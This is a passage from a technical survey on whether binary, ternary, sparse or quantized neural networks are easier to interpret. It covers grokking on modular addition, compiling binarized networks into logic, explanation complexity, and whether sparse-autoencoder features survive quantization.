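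Splitting helps most when neurons are scarce. With 8 clauses, the gains shrink as the original network gets wider. With 8 neurons, the gains grow with the number of clauses up to about 16 and then level off, presumably because even the split network is then too small to separate everything. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, a random split raised the accuracy of a classifier with 4 hidden neurons from 32.7% to 51.3%. On the easier FashionMNIST, with 10 neurons, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.1%. Splits based on estimated groups of features did no better than random ones on these tasks, probably because the estimates missed the real features.

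These experiments favor sparsity over discreteness as a way to reduce mixing, but only when the network also gains neurons that can represent some of the features. Zeroing weights in a network of fixed width only removes connections. Kong and colleagues doubled the number of neurons while cutting each neuron's connections, and the results were generally worse when the same number of new neurons had overlapping inputs instead of separate ones. Their networks were small, and they didn't test transformers, where some mixing remains even in models trained to have very few connections.

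## Do binary and ternary networks learn algorithms that people can read?

Binary and ternary weights allow neurons to mix features, but training with them might still produce simpler mechanisms than ordinary training does. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *supposing the 1bit llm paper pans out* suggested that a collection of -1s, 0s and 1s could be much easier to interpret than real numbers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (May 2024), Jason Li tested the hypothesis that discrete weights might lead a transformer to learn a discrete algorithm, which people could follow more easily than the one ordinary transformers learn.

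The task was addition modulo 113, in which the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Full-precision transformers use a different method, which researchers already understood in some detail.

### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorized those pairs, but it got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. In their experiments, this delayed generalization, known as grokking, required either weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training, or another form of regularization.

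The trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the clock algorithm because hours on a clock can be added the same way. Each hour takes up 30°, so adding 3 hours to 10 o'clock means adding 90° to 300°. The result, 390°, is one full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1 o'clock.

1. The embedding turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 10 is at 300°, which gives (0.5, -0.866), and 3 is at 90°, which gives (0, 1).

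2. The middle of the network combines the two points with the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

   cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B - sin A · sin B = 0.5 · 0 - (-0.866) · 1 = 0.866

   sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B = (-0.866) · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5

3. The output weights compare the result with the angle C of every possible answer. The score is cos(A + B - C), which equals cos(A + B) · cos C + sin(A + B) · sin C. For 1 o'clock, at 30°, the score is 1, the highest possible. For 2 o'clock it is 0.866, and for 7 o'clock it is -1.

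With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbors are only 3.2° apart, and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 360° · ka/113. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer gets the top score on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores almost as high on one circle usually scores much lower on another. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

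The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The weights from the neurons to the outputs reduce almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those activations with the formula's values, the loss (the error that training minimizes) rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs clearly hurt performance, while removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%.

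*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the account of the mechanism doesn't explain how the layer of neurons computes the values the algorithm needs. Even so, people could read most of this full-precision network once they looked at frequencies instead of individual weights. To show that binary weights help, a binary network would have to be easier to read than this one.

### The pizza alternative

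Small changes to the transformer can lead it to learn a different algorithm. Step 2 of the clock algorithm multiplies two inputs, which is hard to do with ordinary neurons, and it relies on the attention module for this. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it did not vary with the input, the network learned what they call the pizza algorithm, which also places the numbers on circles but then averages the two points.

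For 10 and 3 on the clock face, the average is (0.25, 0.067). This point is at 15°, half the angle of the correct answer, and only 0.26 of the way from the center of the circle to the edge. The network can recover the answer from the direction of the average, using an operation like taking an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLUs. But the signal gets weaker as the two numbers get farther apart. For 1 and 7, which are on opposite sides of the clock, the average is the center itself and has no direction. Again, the network compensates by using several circles.

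The clock and pizza algorithms give the same answers, but the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two inputs only in the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues used this to tell them apart with a measure called distance irrelevance, which was 0.85 for their example clock network and 0.17 for their example pizza network.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one procedure, so the distinction may matter less than it first seemed. In this procedure, each neuron is active only when the answer falls within a certain arc of one circle, and the outputs combine many arcs to single out one number. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a whole number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and 13.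 If those remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10.

### What changed with binary and ternary weights

Li copied the dimensions of Nanda and colleagues' transformer: one layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream, 4 attention heads and 512 hidden neurons. Li followed the BitNet recipes to make the weights in the attention module and the MLP binary in the main experiment and ternary in a second. Li also added a rescaling step before the output and trained for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 40,000 in the earlier study.

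The binary and ternary networks both grokked with weight decay and failed to grok without it, just like the full-precision one. The binary networks grokked in far fewer epochs and overfitted less at the start. In both kinds of network, a few key frequencies stood out in the embedding, and the outputs were periodic too. Li doesn't report whether these were the frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. Whether they match would tell us little, though, because according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses.

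The binary network differed mainly in being noisier. Frequencies other than the key ones were more prominent, and single-frequency formulas explained its neurons' activations clearly less well than in the full-precision network. The ternary network was between the two. Li concluded that the discrete networks learn similar algorithms based on circles, and that these are, if anything, harder to read.

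The networks with cleaner structure didn't perform better. The ternary network's final test loss was about 0.03 and the binary network's was about 0.01, which correspond to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 97% and 99%. Nanda and colleagues' network reached 0.00000024, though it trained for four times as many epochs.

Li doesn't explain the noise. It may arise because a binary neuron has to use all 128 coordinates of the residual stream. It can respond to one frequency alone only if all the others cancel in a sum of 128 terms with weights of equal size. A ternary neuron can drop some coordinates, which would fit its intermediate level of noise.

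This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the full-precision network. Li shows the periodic patterns in plots but reports no ablations, so the study doesn't establish that the networks depend on the key frequencies. Li also doesn't report distance irrelevance, and acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence of exactly which algorithm the networks learned. The evidence that discrete networks resemble full-precision ones is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular account of how they add.

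Some of the noise may also come from the measurement method, which is designed to detect smooth waves such as cosines. A square wave, which jumps between two values, is about as simple as a cosine, but only 81% of its variance (8/π²) lies at its main frequency, below the 85% threshold that Nanda and colleagues used. Nobody has shown that Li's networks contain square waves, but if they do, this method could make a simple pattern look messy.

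### The layers that stayed at full precision

Li left the embedding and output layers unrestricted because the network failed to train when they were binary. These layers hold only about 13% of the weights (roughly 29,000 of 226,000), but the clock algorithm uses the embedding to place numbers on circles and the output layer to compare the result with each candidate. The network could store its sines and cosines as ordinary decimals and needed binary weights only for the steps in between, so this was a mild test of whether discrete weights push a network away from using circles.

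A stricter test might have given the same result. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks built from square waves solve modular addition almost surely as the number of neurons grows without limit. A network can therefore use the same trigonometric method with two-valued waves instead of smooth ones, so limiting its weights to two values doesn't by itself force it to use a different algorithm.

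### Does it matter that full-precision networks can copy binary ones?

Li also gives two general reasons to doubt that discrete weights will lead to better algorithms. One is that a full-precision network can represent any binary network by using the same weights, while the reverse is false. This is true, but training a full-precision network may not find those weights. Li's reasoning would also imply that no restriction could make networks more readable, since an unrestricted network could always have learned the readable solution.

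Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, show that training can miss an algorithm that a network is able to represent. Their task was to predict strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They set the weights of a small recurrent network by hand so that it kept an exact count, and it was right on every test string, up to 1,500 a's. The best network they trained, with strings of up to 21 a's in its training data, first failed at 73 a's. The hand-set weights were among those training could have selected, but they weren't an optimum of the standard objectives.

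The usual penalties on large weights didn't help. They penalize a weight of 1 more than a weight of 0.387, although 1 is the simpler number. When Lan, Chemla and Katzir instead penalized the number of bits needed to write the weights as fractions, the perfect network became an optimum. A preference for simple values can therefore change which solution is best, even when the unrestricted network could represent all of them. Li found no such benefit from binary weights on modular addition, but the argument about what networks can represent doesn't show that other tasks would give the same result.

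### Does gradient training rule out discrete algorithms?

The other reason is that binary and ternary networks still learn by following gradients, which Li thinks is unlikely to produce a fundamentally different, discrete algorithm. This is too strong as a general rule, because ordinary networks, which also follow gradients, sometimes learn discrete algorithms. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* describes 46 small transformers trained on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, many of them more than 99.999% accurate. Ablations and other tests indicate that they work digit by digit from the left, using an exact procedure that people can follow. The researchers had to add training examples with long chains of carries to get these results.

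Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, converted trained recurrent networks into short Python programs. Their method finds whole-number codes for the network's internal states, then looks for a formula that links each state to the next. It succeeded on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks without restricting the networks' weights.

Modular addition may be a poor place to look for a discrete algorithm. The network in the addition study received separate digits, but in Li's study each number was a single arbitrary token, and nothing in the data showed that 57 comes after 56. Multiplying every number by 3, modulo 113, changes only the labels in the addition table. The familiar method of adding and then subtracting 113 when the sum reaches 113 depends on the usual order of the numbers, which the network can't learn from the data. Representing the numbers as points on circles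 doesn't require that order, because this relabeling only exchanges one frequency for another.

Li also tried only one way of training discrete weights, the basic straight-through estimator. Liu and colleagues describe several variants. Some ignore corrections to latent weights outside the range from -1 to 1, and others replace the jump of rounding with a smooth curve. These variants change the accuracy of binary image classifiers by a few percentage points, but it is unknown whether they change the mechanism. The change might be small, judging by *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which compared several learning rules on addition modulo 31. Every network was clock-like, with a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976, though the rule affected how many frequencies a network relied on.

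Abandoning gradients altogether can give very different results. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. Their score added a network's errors to the number of bits needed to describe it, including its units, connections and weights, which were fractions. On the task of adding two binary numbers, one digit at a time from the right, the search found a network that a person can describe in three steps:

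- One unit adds the two current digits and the carry.
- Another unit halves that total and rounds down, which gives the next carry.
- The output is the total minus twice the new carry.

To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the network first adds the rightmost digits, 1 + 1 = 2, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The next total, including the carried 1, is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so it does the same. The last total is just the carried 1, so the answer is 100, or 4. The network learned this from 400 pairs of small numbers, and Lan, Geyer and colleagues proved that the network is correct for all whole numbers. The best standard recurrent network they trained reached 79.4% on the test pairs.

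People can read and check this network, and the explanation is faithful because it follows directly from the weights. But simple weights are not the only reason the network is readable. The score also rewarded having few units and connections, and the search could choose units that round down, which makes carrying easy. On a harder task, matching two kinds of brackets, the search ended with a network that scored worse than one the researchers had built by hand. Ordinary training also can't easily use the same score, because a count of bits changes in jumps and its gradient provides little information. This partly supports Li's doubts about gradient training, although the objective is as much an obstacle as the gradients.

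### Studies beyond modular addition

A later LessWrong post, *toy models of superposition what about bitnets*, repeated some of Elhage and colleagues' experiments with BitNet-style layers. In one, a network had to represent 20 features with 5 neurons. Superposition appeared much as it does in ordinary networks. When each feature was present about 3% of the time, the BitNet version had slightly less superposition and arranged features more neatly in opposite pairs. The post's author considers this too little work to support strong conclusions.

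A literature search found no study that traces circuits, interprets neurons or trains an SAE in a full language model trained with binary or ternary weights, though one may exist for a family such as TriLM or Bonsai. The closest work is a company blog post, Divinci AI's *When the Circuit Dissolves*, which reports that the weight matrices of two such models look almost random by one statistical measure. That measure doesn't identify any mechanism, and an update to the post reports the same pattern in 8-bit and 4-bit models.

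Li suggested checking whether ternary language models, like full-precision ones, develop induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Nine of the 29 models that Georganas and colleagues measured are TriLM models, which were trained in ternary form from the start and would be suitable for this test. Language would also be a better test than modular addition of whether discrete weights make features easier to identify, because a language model has to represent far more features.

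## Can a network with discrete values be rewritten as logic, and does that explain it?

Nobody has yet worked out a clear algorithm from the weights of a binary transformer. But in some smaller networks, every input, weight and activation has only two possible values. A computer can translate such a network exactly into logic made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, and then answer exact questions about it, such as how many inputs lead to a given decision. Even so, a person may be unable to follow the translation.

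### How a neuron becomes a rule

A step activation outputs 1 if the neuron's sum reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. If the network's inputs are also 0s and 1s, every neuron receives and returns only 0s and 1s. Each neuron, and the network as a whole, is then a Boolean function, meaning a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of 0-or-1 inputs.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) points out that a neuron doesn't need binary weights to be rewritten as logic. One of its examples is a neuron with inputs A, B and C, weights 1.15, 0.95 and -1.05, and a threshold of 0.52. If C is 0, either A or B is enough to turn the neuron on, but if C is 1, both are needed. A neuron with weights 1, 1 and -1 and a threshold of 1 follows the same rule. Both neurons can be written as logic because they have a step activation. BitNet language models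 have coarse weights but 8-bit activations, so their neurons aren't Boolean functions of this kind.

Binary weights make each neuron's rule much simpler. Take a neuron with five inputs, each +1 (on) or -1 (off), and the weights (+1, -1, +1, +1, -1). It outputs +1 if its weighted sum is at least 0. Each product of an input and its weight is +1 if the two match and -1 if they differ, so with m matches the sum is

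m - (5 - m) = 2m - 5

This is at least 0 when m is 3 or more. The neuron's rule is therefore "at least 3 of these 5 conditions (called literals in logic) hold: x₁ is on, x₂ is off, x₃ is on, x₄ is on, x₅ is off". The input (+1, +1, +1, -1, -1) satisfies the first, third and fifth, so the neuron outputs +1.

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proves that every neuron in a binarized network (one with binary weights and activations), except those whose output never changes, reduces to a rule of the form "at least k of these n literals". Such networks usually also rescale each neuron's sum with several learned decimals before the step activation. These decimals don't appear in the rule, because they only change the whole number k and, if the scaling factor is negative, negate the literals.

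A decision diagram turns the rule into a series of questions. It goes through the inputs in order and keeps a tally of matches and mismatches, and it stops when either count reaches 3. Each undecided tally is one node of the diagram:

| Inputs checked so far | Undecided tallies (matches-mismatches) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0-0 |
| 1 | 1-0, 0-1 |
| 2 | 2-0, 1-1, 0-2 |
| 3 | 2-1, 1-2 |
| 4 | 2-2 |

The diagram has nine nodes, while a full table of inputs has 32 rows. In general, the diagram has k(n - k + 1) nodes. A neuron with 2,000 inputs and k = 1,000 would need about a million nodes, so one neuron's diagram can be far too large to read even when its rule fits in a sentence.

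The diagram stays this small because only the number of matching inputs matters. With arbitrary weights, it also matters which inputs match, and the number of nodes can grow on the order of 2^(n/2). Whole-number weights limit the size to the order of n · W, where W is the sum of the sizes of all the weights and the threshold. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of precision on single neurons that read 256 pixels and told handwritten 0s from 1s. The neurons were about 97.8% accurate with weights of one decimal digit and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Coarse weights therefore make a neuron easier for a computer to analyze.

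### Compiling a whole network

To translate a whole network, Shi and colleagues convert each neuron into a small circuit of logic gates, then connect these circuits the way the neurons are connected. The resulting circuit computes the same function as the network but is still hard to analyze, because its parts share inputs. If two parts each output true for half of all inputs, both might output true for half of the inputs, for none of them, or for anything in between.

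The last step therefore rebuilds the circuit in a more restricted form. The parts that feed an AND gate cannot share any inputs, so a program can count the solutions of each part separately and multiply the counts. The parts that feed an OR gate can never be true at the same time, so the program can add their counts. Counting all the inputs that lead to a decision then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. However, rebuilding the circuit may make it enormous.

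For simple image classifiers, the logic circuit can stay small. Shi and colleagues trained a network with two layers of small filters and one output neuron to tell 0s from 1s in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. It was 98.74% accurate, and its final circuit had 5,900 nodes. They also trained two networks with the same design to tell 1s from 2s, starting from different random weights. Their test accuracies were close, at 98.18% and 96.93%, but reversing the first network's decision took an average of 11.77 pixel changes over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, while reversing the second's took only 3.62. The circuits give these averages exactly, whereas testing on sample images could only estimate them.

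Zhang and colleagues tried to compile binarized networks that sort handwritten digits into ten classes. They shrank the images to as few as nine pixels and limited each run to eight hours.

| Inputs, hidden neurons by layer, classes | Accuracy | Diagram nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 20, 10 | 12.2% | 288 | about 0 seconds |
| 16, 32, 10 | 28.6% | 18,864 | 0.8 seconds |
| 16, 64, 32, 10 | 25.1% | 17,636 | 28 seconds |
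| 36, 15, 10, 10 | 27.1% | 152,830,875 | 3 hours |
| 64, 10, 10 | 49.2% | none | over 8 hours |

None of the networks compiled over all possible inputs classified even 30% of the digits correctly, where guessing would get about 10%. The first network to approach 50% was already too large to compile this way.

For larger networks, compilation was practical only for images close to a particular image. For a network with 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 87% accuracy, compiling its behavior on every image within four pixel changes of a given digit took 17 seconds on average. Five changes took about 7 minutes, and six took about 3 hours, with one of the ten attempts at six running out of time. Four changes cover about 16 billion of the roughly 10²³⁶ possible images.

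More recent work has mostly improved solvers, which answer one question at a time without compiling the network. Many solvers first break each neuron's rule into simple logical clauses, which can produce millions of clauses for a few hundred neurons. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that solvers that work directly with "at least k" rules avoid this and have handled thousands of neurons. The paper's solver also writes a proof that a separate program can check. When tested on whether small changes to an input could alter the decision, it produced checked proofs for 99% of the cases in which no such change existed, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. On the harder task of estimating how many changes would alter the decision, it produced checked answers for 86% of cases, compared with 4%. Checking the proofs also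 exposed a bug in the solver.

A network with thousands of neurons is still far smaller than a language model. In a language model, the 2,000-input neuron described earlier would be one of many thousands, and its inputs would not be binary.

### Which inputs are enough for a decision

The compiled form of a network can explain individual decisions. A prime-implicant explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, and that loses this guarantee if we drop any value from the set. In the five-input neuron above, the input (+1, +1, +1, -1, -1) has exactly three matches, so there is only one such explanation: x₁ is on, x₃ is on and x₅ is off.

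A decision can have many explanations. If all five inputs match, any three of them are enough to turn the neuron on, which gives ten explanations. A neuron with 2,000 matching inputs and a threshold of 1,000 has about 10⁶⁰⁰ explanations, each with 1,000 inputs. In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) distinguishes what is sufficient for a decision from what minimal change would reverse it. Changing any one matching input turns the five-input neuron off if only three match, but three must change if all five match.

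Shi and colleagues trained a network to tell 0s from 1s, and found that three white pixels in one image were enough to guarantee that the network would classify it as a 0. They kept those pixels and changed the rest so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. The three-pixel explanation was correct and exposed a weakness in the network, but it didn't describe anything a person would recognize as the shape of a zero.

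A prime-implicant explanation can't show how the hidden units work, because it depends only on which inputs lead to which outputs. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the task is to recognize a flower, the common hollyhock, from four yes-or-no features. For a plant with all four features, deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves are enough to classify it as a hollyhock. This is true of any classifier that computes the same function, whether it is a decision tree or a neural network.

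The binarized network for the task has five hidden neurons, and we can see from its weights that each one responds to exactly one of the five combinations of features that count as a hollyhock. The network is therefore a lookup table, and no neuron checks for deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves on their own. The explanation correctly predicts the network's output but doesn't describe its mechanism.

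Compiling a network can still reveal some facts about its hidden units. Shi and colleagues noticed that a block of pixels near the middle of the image had no effect on the output of their 0-or-1 classifier. Only one filter in the second layer used those pixels, and the compiled circuit proved that the output never depended on that filter. This result was easy to interpret only because the filter had no effect.

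*From Constraints to Causality* (Chan, Tarraf and colleagues, 2026) follows the computation more directly by converting a binarized network into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as each step of the computation happens. The paper's example network has two inputs and two hidden neurons. When the first input is -1, changing the second from -1 to +1 raises the first neuron's sum from 0 to 2, which leaves its output unchanged. It also lowers the second neuron's sum from 0 to -2, which flips that neuron's output and reverses the network's decision.

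The trace correctly shows which neuron caused the change. But the most useful description of this network is that it outputs +1 when its two inputs differ, and a person has to work that out from the four possible cases. Even with only two inputs, the network's Petri net has 66 places and 60 transitions. For a network with thousands of neurons, a complete trace would be at least as hard to follow as the weights, unless someone found a way to group its steps.

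### How hard it is to find explanations

Audemard and colleagues compared several kinds of classifier on nine queries. Three concern explanations of a decision, including prime-implicant explanations and the smallest changes that would reverse it. The other six are checks on the classifier as a whole, such as counting the inputs in a class or testing whether a feature is irrelevant. For decision trees, all nine are tractable, meaning they can be answered in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree (per answer, when a query has a list of answers). For binarized networks, all nine are NP-hard, so a method that always answered any one of them in polynomial time would also give efficient methods for many other problems where none is known.

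The proof relies on a binarized network being able to represent any logical formula made of clauses, with one hidden neuron for each clause. Given a formula, Audemard and colleagues construct a classifier that always answers "no" if the formula has no solution, and sometimes answers "yes" if it has one. They then ask for an explanation of a particular "no". The explanation is empty if the formula has no solution, because the answer is guaranteed without fixing any inputs, but must contain at least one input if the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding explanations could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula has a solution, which is the standard NP-hard problem.

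Decision trees have an advantage partly because the comparison measures the difficulty of a query relative to the model's size. A tree for the five-input neuron needs 20 leaves. A tree for "at least 51 of these 101 literals" needs about 4 × 10²⁹ leaves, while a binarized network can compute the same function with one neuron. That tree would be too large to store, even though queries about it are easy relative to its size.

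The ranking also depends on the question. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares multilayer networks with single linear neurons and with decision trees and related diagrams. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision is easy for a single neuron but NP-hard for a decision tree. (Audemard and colleagues consider an easier query, which accepts any set from which no input can be dropped, even if a smaller set exists.) Counting the inputs that lead to a decision is easy for a tree but hard for a single neuron with arbitrary weights. If the neuron's weights are +1 and -1, counting becomes easy too, because the neuron's diagram is small. Both questions are hard for multilayer networks. Binary weights therefore make counting easy for a single neuron, but it becomes hard again when neurons are combined.

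These results limit methods that must work for every network, but a particular small network may still be easy to explain. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) found exact prime-implicant explanations for binarized networks that distinguished pairs of handwritten digits, taking about half a second per explanation on average. The explanations were rather long, averaging 19 to 30 pixels depending on the pair. When the team accepted explanations that held for 99% of the ways of filling in the other pixels, the averages fell to between 9 and 13. But estimating those percentages took average times of 28 seconds to almost 6 minutes, and on one pair of digits 11 of 100 attempts ran out of time.

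Computational difficulty is also a poor measure of how hard a model is for people to read. Audemard and colleagues prove that all nine queries are NP-hard for decision lists, which are series of if-then rules, and conclude that such lists are "poorly intelligible". Other researchers count decision lists among the most interpretable models. Both can be right, since the proof covers lists of any length, while a person can easily follow a list of four rules.

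### Networks small enough to read

One way to get a readable network is to keep it small from the start. In *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks*, Leblanc and Germain (2022) grow networks with step activations one neuron at a time. The weights can take any value, but in their experiments each neuron in the first layer reads at most two inputs. The method chooses those inputs with the Lasso, then tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that best separates high values from low ones. The next neuron is trained to predict the remaining error. The method also repeatedly revisits earlier neurons and replaces them when this reduces the error.

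On a standard set of housing data, this produced a network with five hidden neurons that predicts the typical house price in an area, in units of $100,000:

- Start with 1.00.
- Add 1.27 if the median income is above $65,460.
- Add 1.01 if 0.59 times the median age of the houses, plus the median income in thousands of dollars, is above 63.56.
- Add 0.60 if the median income is above $28,200.
- Add 0.36 if the area has more than 622 bedrooms.
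- Add 0.27 if the median age of the houses is above 20 years.

Take an area with a median income of $50,000, a median house age of 30 years and 700 bedrooms. All the conditions except the first hold, so the prediction is 1.00 + 1.01 + 0.60 + 0.36 + 0.27 = 3.24, or $324,000. Leblanc and Germain grew the network until it was at least as accurate as a decision tree with three levels of questions. They argue that the network is easier to use in one respect, because each condition adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, while the effect of an answer in a tree depends on the answers before it.

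The method had the lowest error on three of seven datasets when compared with five other ways of training networks with binary activations or weights. Its networks were generally much smaller, with only 3 to 6 hidden neurons on three of the datasets, where the best competing networks had layers of 100 to 1,000. But on a bicycle rental dataset its error was about twice that of the best competitor, even with two hidden layers and up to 259 neurons in a layer, and on a parking dataset its best network had 1,000 neurons. The competing methods also did surprisingly badly on some datasets, which makes the method's wins less impressive.

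Like the apnea score, the housing network is readable mainly because it is short and its inputs already have names. The step activations also help because they turn each neuron into a condition that either holds or doesn't. A second hidden layer would lose much of this readability because its inputs would be the results of earlier conditions.

Logic-gate networks take discreteness and sparsity almost to their limit. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen and colleagues (2022) gave each neuron two inputs, chosen at random before training. There are only 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no inputs, such as AND, OR and "exactly one of the two". During training, each neuron computes a weighted mixture of all 16. Afterwards it keeps only the rule with the largest weight, so the finished network has no numerical weights.

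In 2024, a convolutional network of 61 million logic gates reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A reader can say exactly what any gate does to its two inputs, but not what those inputs represent in the photograph. Limiting each gate to two inputs makes each step simple but spreads the computation over more steps.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

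In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods for studying brains on a much smaller discrete circuit whose wiring and purpose are known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record the state of every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons of a brain.

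In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest mattered for some games but not others. Even so, the chip has no transistors specific to Donkey Kong. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs may be part of a general operation, such as addition, that the game relies on in a way the other two don't.

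Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity was strongly related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the function of these transistors isn't to represent brightness. They then searched for patterns shared by many transistors and recovered some real signals, including the chip's clock. They concluded that the methods found interesting structure in the data but didn't meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

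These methods closely resemble the ones interpretability researchers use on neural networks, including ablation. The circuit was discrete and the recordings were complete, so noisy units or missing data can't explain the failure. The choice of behaviors was probably part of the problem, because a whole video game uses nearly every function of the chip. Testing single instructions, such as adding two numbers, would have had a better chance of locating the adder.

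Engineers, however, understand this chip very well. They know it as a hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and storage cells, and these form larger units that fetch, decode and carry out instructions. Each level has names and a specification, so an engineer can explain an addition without mentioning transistors. Jonas and Kording themselves use this hierarchy to judge what the methods missed.

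The chip therefore shows that people can understand a large discrete circuit if they know how its parts group into larger ones. Its engineers knew this because they designed the chip in layers and wrote the design down. Training produces no such document, so researchers have to discover the intermediate parts of a trained network, which may not divide into parts as cleanly as the chip does.

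## Does rounding or pruning a trained model make its features clearer?

Most of what researchers know about the features inside large language models comes from studying full-precision versions, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Engineers then round or prune the models to make them cheaper to run. This compression could make the features clearer by removing weights the model doesn't need, or it could make features that researchers had already identified harder to recognize. A compressed model can't learn a new mechanism from scratch, as it could if it were trained with ternary weights. It also has to keep all its abilities, unlike a model pruned to isolate the circuit for one task.

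### Testing whether old features persist

In the usual test, researchers run the same text through the original and compressed models, then pass the activations from the same layer of each through one SAE trained on the original model. This gives each feature two lists of activations, with one entry per token, and the researchers correlate the two lists. A correlation of 1 means the lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

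Suppose a feature's activations on six tokens are (0, 0, 4, 0, 2, 0) in the original model. If they are (0, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0) in the compressed model, the correlation between the two sets of activations is 1, because only the scale has changed. If they are (0, 2, 4, 0, 0, 0), the feature responds to the second token instead of the fifth, and the correlation falls to 0.71.

This test measures whether the original model's features persist after compression, so it can't detect whether the compressed model is easier to understand. If every feature scored 1, the compressed model would be exactly as clear as the original, at least as seen through this SAE. If every feature scored 0, explanations of the original would no longer apply, but the compressed model might be harder to understand, or it might have clearer features that the old SAE can't represent.

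*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) applied the test to the language models Pythia-70M (70 million weights) and Google's Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). Duan rounded the attention and MLP weights to the nearest available level, with a separate scale for each neuron. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. The counts include only features that were active on more than one token in a thousand.

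The table also gives the change in perplexity, where a rise means that the model is less certain about the next token.

| Bits per weight | Pythia: features surviving | Pythia: perplexity | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | -5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
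| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Rounding Gemma to 7 bits improved its perplexity but degraded 18.7% of its features. Perplexity also improved on five other samples of text, by between 6.3% and 6.7%. An engineer who looked only at perplexity would conclude that the rounding was harmless or even helpful.

The improvement may still be due to the test conditions. Gemma's perplexity before rounding was 459 when Duan gave it text in short blocks and 46 with longer passages, both high for a model of this size. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports 410 for the same model and describes that as anomalously high. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 4.0% with short blocks but fell by 3.5% with longer passages. The survival figures don't use perplexity, so these doubts apply more to the comparison between the two measures than to the finding that features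 were lost.

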